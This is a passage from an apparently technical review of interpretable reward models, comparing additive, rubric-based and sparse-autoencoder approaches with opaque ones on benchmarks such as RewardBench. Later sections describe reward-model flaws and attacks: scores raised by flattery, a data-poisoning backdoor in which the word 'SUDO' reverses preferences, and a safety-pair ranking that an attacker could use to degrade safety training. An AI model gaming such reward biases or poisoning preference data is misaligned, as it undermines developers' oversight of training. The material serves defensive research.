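Here rᵢ is the answer's rating on quality i. The weights gᵢ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the ratings tend to be higher for longer answers, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, choosing the multiplier λᵢ to remove this correlation.

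Because of the gate, the score is not additive overall. Suppose answer A is rated 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, and answer B is rated 0.4 and 0.8. If the gate weights safety at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2, A wins by 0.78 to 0.48. If it weights them at 0.1 and 0.9, B wins by 0.76 to 0.36. No fixed pair of weights could produce both rankings.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM's score is an exact weighted sum, so a reader can break down each comparison. But no single list of weights describes the model across prompts, and the gate that sets the weights is an opaque neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Nadaf also found that ArmoRM's preferences form at much less consistent depths in the network than those of Skywork's single-score model, and attributes this to the gate.

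ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, while the ordinary reward model that supplied its lower layers scored 83.6. Wang and colleagues left those layers unchanged, so the gain comes from the ratings and the gate. But they also trained the gate on about a million preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of named features from the effect of more data.

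Concept bottleneck reward models have a similar design. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) use ten named concepts in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, again with weights that depend on the prompt. They criticize ArmoRM for including near-duplicate ratings, such as two for helpfulness from different datasets, and for never testing whether its predicted ratings are accurate.

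Their main concern is the cost of labels. A concept label records which of two answers is better in one respect, such as coherence, so labeling every pair on ten concepts takes ten judgments per pair. Laguna and colleagues buy only the labels from which the model should learn most, as measured by the expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. The averages are over versions of the model that all fit the labels so far. If every version gives answer A a 50% chance of being more coherent, the gain is 0, because their predictions are all the same. If half give 90% and half give 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would show which versions are wrong.

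Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Predictions of the ten concepts improved faster than when they collected labels at random, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. However, GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of the concepts. Nothing else could influence a preference, so this experiment can't measure how much accuracy named features lose on real human choices.

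A readable model can be a decision tree instead of a sum. In January 2025, Min Li published a reward model that predicts five ratings for each answer and feeds the differences between two answers' ratings into a tree. A reader can follow any decision through at most three comparisons, starting with which answer is more helpful. The model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the Skywork model it was built from. However, the tree can't score a single answer, and the ratings come from an opaque network with 27 billion parameters.

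### Scoring answers against written rubrics

Most recent work on named features uses rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a good answer. Usually a language model or an expert writes a new rubric for each prompt, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, but only a few of the 19 methods it tabulates combine the criteria this way.

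*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by dividing the points it earns by the total available. One of the paper's medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. A formula yields 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because a full correction is risky. The table applies the paper's rubric, with the weights used in training, to two invented answers. One recommends the full 780 mEq, and the other just says to give 150 mEq over four hours.

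| Criterion | Weight | "Give 780" | "Give 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | no | no |
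| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | no |
| **Score** | | **0.32** | **0.19** |

The answer with five times the recommended dose scores highest. Each criterion is sensible, but adding the scores can let points for method outweigh a dangerous conclusion.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and had it choose one overall rating. Policies trained this way did best, but developers who use this method lose the fixed weighted sum, which the researchers describe as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the assigned points with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates better answers from worse ones. Policies trained with this model scored 1.7 points higher than policies trained with ordinary GRPO.

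*Rubrics as Rewards* compares rubrics with judges that have no rubric, not with trained reward models. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare checklists with trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They started from the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampled two answers to each prompt and used different scorers to decide which was better. They then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, using the same prompts and procedure for every scorer. The checklist score is a weighted average of a larger Qwen model's ratings on criteria written for each prompt.

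| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

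(The paper prints 76.0 for Skywork on IFEval, but the four scores behind that figure average 76.4.)

The first three benchmarks test whether a chatbot follows detailed instructions, and checklists do best on all of them, partly because these benchmarks check the same kind of requirement that a checklist contains. On AlpacaEval, which uses more ordinary requests, Skywork's opaque reward model leads by almost 9 points. The checklist itself helps, since the same judge did worse on every benchmark without one (third row).

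Checklists were also worse at predicting preferences. On RewardBench, they picked the preferred answer in 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and trailed by 9 to 10 points on difficult chats and on reasoning. Viswanathan and colleagues say they didn't design the method for safety training.

### What named features miss, and how defenders reply

A list of named features can leave out something that people reward. For example, none of Go and colleagues' 13 questions is about whether an answer agrees with the user. Developers may like this omission because they don't want to reward flattery, but if annotators prefer flattering answers and rate them as more helpful, the fit can still reward flattery through the weight on helpfulness. No weight in the model would show this separately. Discovered features are more likely to reveal such a preference.

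*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) provides evidence that models often write the wrong criteria. On RubricBench, a set of difficult preference pairs in which superficial qualities often mislead judges, the same judge chose the better answer 59.0% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% of the time with human-written rubrics. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models listing qualities shared by most good answers, such as clarity, while people name the detail that separates two similar answers.

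Sun and colleagues learn the criteria from preferences. A language model proposes criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one in preference pairs. Training then fits a weight for each criterion and a selector that picks up to six of them for each prompt. This raised accuracy on RubricBench to 82.8%, compared with 61.0% for an opaque Skywork reward model. Because RubricBench deliberately includes misleading pairs, this gap is larger than it would be on typical data. On standard benchmarks, Sun and colleagues describe their method only as competitive with dedicated reward models. On safety, it scored 83.8%, still below the 92.5% achieved with human rubrics.

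Named features also take more compute to obtain. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight high-end GPUs to judge the answers to 130,000 prompts, whereas training each policy took about three hours. Taking 5 judgments per criterion instead of 25 cut the judging time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. For a smaller training run on roughly 320 prompts, however, *Autorubric* (2026) reports a total judging cost of only about $12.

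The most serious objection is that the judge becomes the opaque part. In the Mona Lisa example, we can see that GPT-3.5 rated a false answer above average for accuracy, but not why. Shan and Shao warn that the wording and format of a criterion can also change the scores.

Defenders reply that a narrow question is easier to check than an overall score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that separate verdicts let researchers analyze a judge's errors criterion by criterion. For some criteria that don't need a judge, such as how often a letter appears, Viswanathan and colleagues use short programs. Wording may also matter less than critics fear. When Go and colleagues paraphrased all their questions, the win rate with Flan-T5-XL fell from 74.2% to 71.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

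These replies are strongest for criteria that a person or a program can check quickly. It is easy to check whether an answer contains three commas, but an expert may take as long to decide whether a medical answer is factually correct as to decide which of two answers is better.

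## The case that the restriction costs accuracy

Movva and colleagues, who recommend using sparse features, provide the clearest measurement of the accuracy lost. They developed a method for describing what people reward in preference data, then tested how well its features predict people's choices. On average, the features did slightly worse than the dense text embeddings they were derived from, and on some datasets they did much worse. Dense inputs have also done better in tests on simpler classification tasks. A sum of separate terms provably cannot represent certain preferences, such as wanting a chatbot to refuse harmful requests but comply with harmless ones.

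### Predicting choices from 32 features

Movva and colleagues call their method WIMHF, after the title of their paper. It has four steps.

1. An OpenAI model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract answer B's list from answer A's.
2. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, with a separate dictionary of 32 features for each dataset. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does.
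3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a label. The researchers then test each label on other pairs, as described earlier, and discard the ones that fail.
4. A logistic regression with one weight per feature predicts which answer people chose.

On average, 19.6 of the 32 labels pass the test in step 3. When the researchers replaced the dictionary with 32 of the embedding's own numbers, only 12.7 passed. With principal components, a standard way of compressing data, 4.9 passed. The dictionary therefore makes the inputs much easier to name. Like an additive reward model, WIMHF adds up weighted features, but it takes a pair of answers as input, so it can't score a single answer.

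The table gives AUCs for five datasets. The reward model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, and the last column shows the share of its improvement over chance that the sparse features achieve.

| Dataset | Reward model | Dense embeddings | Sparse features | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by chatbot users) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations on contested topics) | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
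| Community Alignment (answers reflecting different values) | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| **Average** | **0.766** | **0.703** | **0.672** | **67%** |

On average, about two thirds of the shortfall lies between the embeddings and the reward model, so that part would remain even if the dictionary lost nothing. The loss from sparsity varies widely across datasets, from 0.003 AUC on PRISM to 0.053 on Reddit and 0.060 on HH-RLHF, where the sparse features do little better than guessing. Movva and colleagues suggest that simple rules explain some datasets less well than others. Enlarging the dictionary from 32 features to 128 didn't raise the average AUC, so adding more features of the same kind probably wouldn't recover the loss.

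The figures may also understate how much accuracy a general-purpose reward model would lose, because they leave out questions that have a correct answer. The researchers suspect that part of the gap that remains without them reflects whether an answer is right for its particular prompt.

The features capture some of people's reasons. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model check whether any active features matched the explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The high figure for random features suggests the test was lenient. A feature counted as a match if the annotator mentioned the same topic, whether or not they liked it.

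WIMHF also found that the strongest preference in the LMArena data is against refusals, which lower an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the labels of the 1,000 strongest cases and trained an ordinary reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on other subjects didn't change measurably.

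Readable features exposed errors in the data here, as they did in Rudin's work on the electrical grid, but the model that benefited was opaque.

### What a sum cannot express

Suppose people want a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. An additive score can include a term f for whether the request is harmful and a term g for whether the answer refuses. The possible scores are:

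| Request | Score of a refusal | Score of a compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | f(harmful) + g(refuses) | f(harmful) + g(complies) |
| Harmless | f(harmless) + g(refuses) | f(harmless) + g(complies) |

For a harmful request, the refusal should score higher. Both scores in that row contain f(harmful), so this requires

g(refuses) > g(complies).

For a harmless request, the compliant answer should score higher, which requires

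g(complies) > g(refuses).

These conditions contradict each other. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of f or g, so replacing weights with flexible curves doesn't help, and neither does collecting more data.

The term f turns out to have no effect at all. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt x, so the difference between their scores is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = f(x) + g(A) − f(x) − g(B) = g(A) − g(B).

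Preference pairs therefore contain no information about f. f also doesn't matter when the reward model trains a policy with GRPO, which subtracts the average score of several answers to the same prompt. In an additive model, any feature that depends only on the prompt is useless. The prompt can affect a preference only by changing how much some property of the answer counts, and a sum of separate terms cannot represent such a change.

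Unlike a reward model, which only has to compare answers to the same prompt, a model of pneumonia deaths compares people of different ages, so a separate curve for age improves its predictions.

The effect on average accuracy can still be small. Suppose 16% of pairs set a refusal against a compliant answer, which is how often WIMHF's refusal feature is active on LMArena. If the request is harmful in 30% of these pairs, the best additive model always scores the compliant answer higher and gets 4.8% of all pairs wrong. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the measured loss is only 2.4 percentage points. A benchmark average would barely show this loss, even though the model would score the compliant answer higher for every harmful request.

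The real datasets contain similar cases. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that annotators rejected these answers because the topic was irrelevant. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. A single negative weight on sustainability would also penalize answers to someone who asks how to reduce their carbon footprint. An opaque model trained on the same pairs could make this mistake too, but it could learn the distinction from suitable examples, while an additive model would also need a feature that reflects relevance.

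Flippant jokes are another example, since they raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and a single weight for jokes then averages the conflicting preferences. An opaque model can infer the kind of conversation from the prompt.

### Features that combine the request and the answer

Defenders of additive models can reply that the proof applies only if "harmful request" and "refuses" are separate features. A dictionary may also contain the combined feature "refuses a harmful request". Suppose "refuses" has a weight of −1, the combined feature has a weight of +3, and each has a strength of 1 when active. Refusing a harmless request then adds −1, refusing a harmful one adds +2, and complying with either adds 0. The score is still a sum, but it now ranks all four cases correctly.

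Such features do occur in HH-RLHF, where one WIMHF feature represents engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing, and another represents deflecting a question instead of answering it directly. Each lowers the predicted win rate by 14 points. WIMHF found the first even though it reads only the answers, probably because an answer often reveals what the user asked for. This is easier for SARM's encoder, which reads activations computed from both the prompt and the answer.

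But an autoencoder learns the combinations that help it reconstruct its input, and these may not be the ones that matter for preferences. The Community Alignment dictionary has a feature for emphasizing sustainability but none for emphasizing it when the user has asked about it. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Fifty kinds of request and 50 properties of answers make 2,500 combinations, and many would appear in too few preference pairs to estimate their weights reliably.

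Combined features can also make a score harder to read. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn about absorption, in which a specialized feature takes over part of a more general one. For example, when "refuses a harmful request" is active, the general feature "refuses" may stay at zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't refuse. The decision about which requests are harmful also moves into the encoder, where nobody can read it.

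Another solution is to add terms for pairs of features, as GA2M does for patient data. These terms keep the interaction visible, and a dictionary of 32 features has only 496 pairs. For the refusal example, though, the model would also need features that describe the prompt. Weights that vary with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, solve the same problem but usually come from an opaque network.

Movva and colleagues used dense embeddings to test how much interactions between the prompt and the answer matter. Adding terms that combine the two embeddings raised the average AUC from 0.717 to 0.726. On HH-RLHF, the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes about a fifth of the gap between the embeddings and the fine-tuned reward model. These simple interactions therefore explain some of the shortfall, but most of it must come from more complicated interactions or another cause.

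Weights can also vary between people. In Community Alignment, most annotators prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The researchers gave each annotator a separate weight for this feature, based on up to 16 of that person's conversations, and AUC on their other conversations rose by up to 1.1%. Adjusting a single named weight is an easy way to recover some accuracy without affecting political and moral preferences.

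### Weak single effects in HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also argue that interactions matter in HH-RLHF. They first compared preferred and rejected answers on one property at a time and found very small differences. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and similarity to the prompt hardly differed. Refusals made up 72 to 73% of both groups, a rate so high that the detector probably counted many answers that weren't refusals.

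Next, they trained ten language models to predict the preferences, with and without four of these properties as additional inputs. These are the results for the best model.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and all four properties | 0.84 |

Each property has little effect by itself, but the predictions improve, so Oprea and Bâra conclude that interactions among the properties influence preferences. The refusal rates fit this explanation. If annotators prefer refusals when a request is harmful and answers when it is harmless, refusals can be equally common among preferred and rejected answers. However, they would also be equally common if annotators didn't care about refusals.

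The AUCs don't settle the question. The gains from adding each property separately sum to 0.16, but adding all four together gains only 0.10, which looks more like overlap than interaction. The model's formula includes interaction terms, but Oprea and Bâra report no results without them. The text-only model may also have been poorly trained, because an encoder that reads the whole text already has access to most of this information. The improved model still uses its opaque text encoder, so the results show that named properties can help an opaque model but not that they can replace one.

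### Sparse features in ordinary classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse and dense inputs much more broadly, though not on preferences. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a message is spam or whether a headline appeared on a front page.

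The sparse probes used features from published dictionaries for the model Gemma-2-9B. Each probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The dense probes were fitted directly to the activations using five methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network.

Someone who tries many sparse probes and reports the best test result will benefit from luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a developer who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and checked whether adding sparse probes to the options improves the developer's test results. With up to 1,024 training examples, the developer would choose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC would fall slightly. On those 14 tasks, the best dense probe would have done better on average.

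Sparse features gave no meaningful average improvement with very few training examples or very unequal classes, although the researchers had expected them to help most when the data are poor. Sparse probes also did no better than dense logistic regression when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. A second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same overall result.

Sparse probes often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one feature separated the English examples almost perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature responds to the English words, not to the idea of a living room. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar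 kinds of prompts. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. These findings count against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that sparse features work better on a policy's own answers, although those answers may differ from the training data in other ways than translated texts do.

The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. An earlier study had found a small advantage for sparse probes that combine feature strengths from every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 datasets. When all probes read only the last token, sparse probes beat dense ones on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when only the sparse probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could use it too.

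Lamsiyah and colleagues compare these results with a more favorable study by Gallifant and colleagues, whose dense probes read only the last token. They think this weaker baseline matters, but the studies differ in too many other ways for it to explain the whole disagreement. They recommend starting with a well-tuned dense probe when the target is known in advance, and consider sparse autoencoders more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. Preference prediction involves both situations, because developers know which answer people chose but not why.

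More recent experiments suggest that current autoencoders lose information. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can check which ones an autoencoder recovers. Logistic regression on the activations detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Improved designs have helped only a little on real tasks. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new type of dictionary beat older ones on another benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

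Training the dictionary may also matter less than expected. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes with five features had an accuracy of 0.874 with a fully trained dictionary and 0.848 with one kept partly frozen at its random starting values. Fully freezing the decoder lowered the accuracy to 0.779. In SparseRM, random directions similarly did nearly as well as the selected ones.

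None of these experiments directly measures how much accuracy a reward model loses by using an additive head. Kantamneni and colleagues' sparse probes used at most 128 features, and adding features generally helped, whereas SARM's head can use all 65,536 features in its dictionary. Most of their tasks also involve a single concept, while a preference can depend on many.

### Whether the evidence from tables applies to language

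In the tabular and clinical studies, people had measured and named the inputs before training began. For example, a nurse records a patient's pulse, and the GAM only has to combine it with the other measurements. In an additive reward model, an autoencoder first has to extract the inputs from activations, and the reward head can't use anything the autoencoder misses.

Developers can reduce this loss by training the dictionary differently. *IR³* (2026) adds a penalty for reconstruction errors along the direction that the reward head reads, so that training favors preserving information that affects the score. The paper calls the resulting additive breakdown a reward scorecard. But this method needs a trained reward head, so it is better suited to explaining an opaque reward model than to replacing one.

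The opaque model is also a stronger competitor in language than in tabular prediction. Researchers compare GAMs and boosted trees on the same columns of data. A fine-tuned reward model, however, can adapt its activations to the preference data, while WIMHF uses fixed embeddings. SARM avoids this disadvantage by training the layers below its dictionary, but its features may then drift from their original meanings. Developers may therefore have to choose between inputs that adapt to the task and inputs whose meaning stays fixed. This tradeoff doesn't arise with tabular data, because training can't change what a column for age contains.

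Interactions probably also matter more for preferences than for patient data. In the pneumonia study, adding pairs of features barely raised the AUC, but each patient characteristic could also affect the prediction on its own. In a reward model, the prompt can affect the predicted preference only through an interaction or a combined feature. The small gain from interactions in patient data is therefore weak evidence of how large the gain would be for preferences.

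Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features. The model with 23 named features came within about a point of an opaque reward model, which suggests that a sum can be enough for preferences too when the inputs are good. But a language model first had to rate the answers on those features. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels warn that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful its features are, so developers can't assume that an autoencoder that reconstructs well will supply inputs as good as the named features.

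Noisy labels could still make the measured gap small. In the WIMHF results, the sparse features trail the reward model by 0.016 and 0.051 on LMArena and PRISM, the two datasets where the reward model itself predicts least well, and by 0.08 to 0.20 on the other three. One would expect this pattern if noise hides some of the simpler model's mistakes, but five datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

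Noise can also favor a simple model for a better reason, because a model with few inputs has less capacity to learn wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found one example in a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models relabeled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about a quarter of the original labels. Against that vote, a single sparse feature that responds to ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as dense logistic regression, and considerably more accurate on the sentences whose original labels were wrong.

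## The case for keeping the opaque reward model and inspecting it

Movva and colleagues used readable features to find harmful labels in preference data, but they then trained an ordinary opaque reward model on the corrected pairs. Other researchers also prefer to use features to examine an accurate opaque model or its training data and correct the faults they find, while the opaque model keeps doing the scoring. Nadaf's library *reward-lens* supports this approach. It avoids most of the loss in accuracy but gives up an exact account of the score, so developers can show that a feature affects the score without knowing what else does.

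### What autoencoders found in a preference model

In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features. To find the ones that affect the score, they took the 2,000 pairs in HH-RLHF whose two answers received the most different scores. Removing every feature in turn and rescoring the answers would have taken too long, so they first estimated the effects from gradients:

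change in score when feature i is removed ≈ −zᵢ · ∂r/∂zᵢ

The derivative ∂r/∂zᵢ is the change in the score per unit of the feature's strength. The researchers then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual changes, which took about a hundredth of the computation of a full search.

Many of the features looked sensible, such as ones for correct grammar or staying on topic. Others reflected preferences no developer would choose. One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know", and removing it raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Web links lowered scores. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. The researchers confirmed these effects by writing new answers, and telling the user they were right also raised scores on questions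 about Huckleberry Finn, whales and planets.

The penalty on links probably comes from the training data, in which 940 pairs had "https://" only in the rejected answer and 199 had it only in the preferred answer.

The features didn't fully explain the reward model's scores. Removing three features related to giving in to the user lowered the scores of answers that gave in, but those answers still scored higher than a plain answer. Features for film titles and famous names seemed important, yet the researchers couldn't use them to manipulate the score. They also didn't compare their method with a simpler one, in which developers read high-scoring answers, guess what raises the score and test the guess.

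### Finding the pairs that teach safety

Features can also help developers trace a reward model's behavior to particular training examples. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained ordinary reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations. For each feature, they added up its strength over all preferred answers (h⁺) and all rejected answers (h⁻), and computed

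s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. It keeps rare features from ranking high by chance. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 0.40, while a feature with totals of 3 and 1 gets 0.02.

GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5. On 100 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

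Li and colleagues use these 32 features to give each pair a safety score. For each answer, they subtract the strength of the unsafe features from the strength of the safe ones and divide by the answer's length. The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's. Training on a pair with a high score strongly pushes the reward model to favor safe behavior.

To test the ranking, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. Flipping a small share of the data greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions but hardly changed it on ordinary chat. Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety accuracy, although the original models already scored 92.3% and 94.9%, which left little room for improvement.

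The ranking therefore finds pairs that matter for safety. An attacker could use it too, since the damage wouldn't show in a test of ordinary chat. But Li and colleagues compared the ranking only with choosing pairs at random or by the gap in reward scores within each pair. A language model that directly rated each pair's relevance to safety might have done just as well without an autoencoder.

### Suppressing a taste for formatting

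Reward models often favor answers with headings, bullet points and bold type, even when the content is wrong. *SteerRM* takes three steps to reduce this bias in a model that has already been trained.

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces such formatting, along with copies that have the same words but no markup.
2. Published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B give the feature strengths for both versions. Each feature's score is its average increase in the Markdown version, divided by a measure of how much that increase varies across the pairs.
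3. Whenever the reward model reads an answer, the program sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining features and passes them on.

The program edits only the first ten layers. The autoencoders come from the original language model, and they reconstruct the reward models' later activations poorly.

The benchmark RM-Bench varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer is better formatted in Easy comparisons, both are formatted the same way in Normal, and the incorrect answer is better formatted in Hard. The table gives accuracy averaged over six Llama-based reward models.

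| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Ten features suppressed | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

A model that ignored formatting would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison. The gap between Easy and Hard shrinks from about 42 points to about 30, so the repair removes a little under a third of the bias. Some of the rest may come from other style differences that the ten features don't detect. The lower Easy score is expected, because formatting no longer helps the model pick the correct answer. The repair also lowers the Normal score by 1 point, possibly because the rebuilt activations are imperfect.

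The last row shows a simpler repair that uses no autoencoder and instead subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations in each layer. It nearly ruins the models. *SteerRM* concludes that this kind of repair requires sparse features, but that conclusion is too strong. In two of the models, Easy accuracy fell to about 20% while Hard accuracy rose to about 81%. The subtraction therefore seems to have overshot and reversed the bias, and a smaller one might have worked.

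One advantage of the method over reading the weights of an additive reward model is that it doesn't depend on feature labels. Using 500 matched pairs, it identified a feature that responds to the asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. The feature's automatic label is about text that highlights key features or attributes of items, so someone who relied on the label could easily have missed it.

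The same procedure raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8% in a reward model built on Gemma. It also reduced the effect of politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected answers lowered the accuracy of Skywork's reward model from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the relevant features raised it to 66.0%. However, developers probably need to choose the features separately for each model. When the researchers applied the formatting features found in Skywork's model to Ai2's Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose by 28 points, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average fell by 6.5 points.

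### Repairing choices that small edits reverse

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, looks at edits that reverse a reward model's choice but shouldn't change which answer people prefer. In one type, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords both answers at the places that affect the score most, until the choice flips. Another type adds a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and a reassurance to the worse one. These warnings aren't entirely neutral, because a person could reasonably trust an answer less after reading one. The last type is a backdoor, in which the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses the choices of a reward model trained on poisoned data.

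On HH-RLHF, a small classifier that read the differences between two answers' sparse feature strengths distinguished reworded pairs from originals with 92 to 95% accuracy. The same classifier got only 51 to 56% with the raw activations. This is an exception to Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that dense inputs usually do at least as well as sparse ones.

The researchers then tried two repairs. Feature steering finds the features that edits strengthen most, and multiplies their strengths by zero or a negative number. Residual correction leaves the reward model alone and adds a second score:

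new score = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · normalized(zᵢ) + b

Training sets the weights so that edited pairs are ranked correctly and the correction stays near zero for unedited pairs. The correction closely resembles an additive reward model, but it only has to fix the opaque model's mistakes.

The table shows results on HH-RLHF for two reward models from Skywork's second series. The researchers kept only pairs that the original model ranked correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it, so accuracy without a repair is 100% on unedited pairs and 0% on edited ones. On RewardBench 2, the original Llama and Qwen models score 87.0 and 83.0.

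| Model and edit | Repair | Unedited pairs | Edited pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, rewording | Steering | 85.8 | 29.5 | 81.4 |
| Llama 8B, rewording | Correction | 93.8 | 20.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 8B, added phrases | Steering | 83.9 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama 8B, added phrases | Correction | 96.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 4B, rewording | Steering | 76.8 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 4B, rewording | Correction | 93.5 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
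| Qwen 4B, added phrases | Steering | 74.8 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 4B, added phrases | Correction | 93.9 | 95.2 | 82.6 |

Steering lowers the Qwen model's RewardBench 2 score by more than 23 points, so keeping the opaque model doesn't guarantee keeping its accuracy. The learned correction barely affects the benchmark, but it reverses 4 to 7% of choices that were right before. It handles added phrases well but repairs only a fifth to a third of the reworded pairs. Steering works better on the backdoor, restoring 95% of the choices on HH-RLHF, while the correction restores only 21%. Both repairs need examples of the fault in advance, so neither can fix a bias that nobody has thought to look for.

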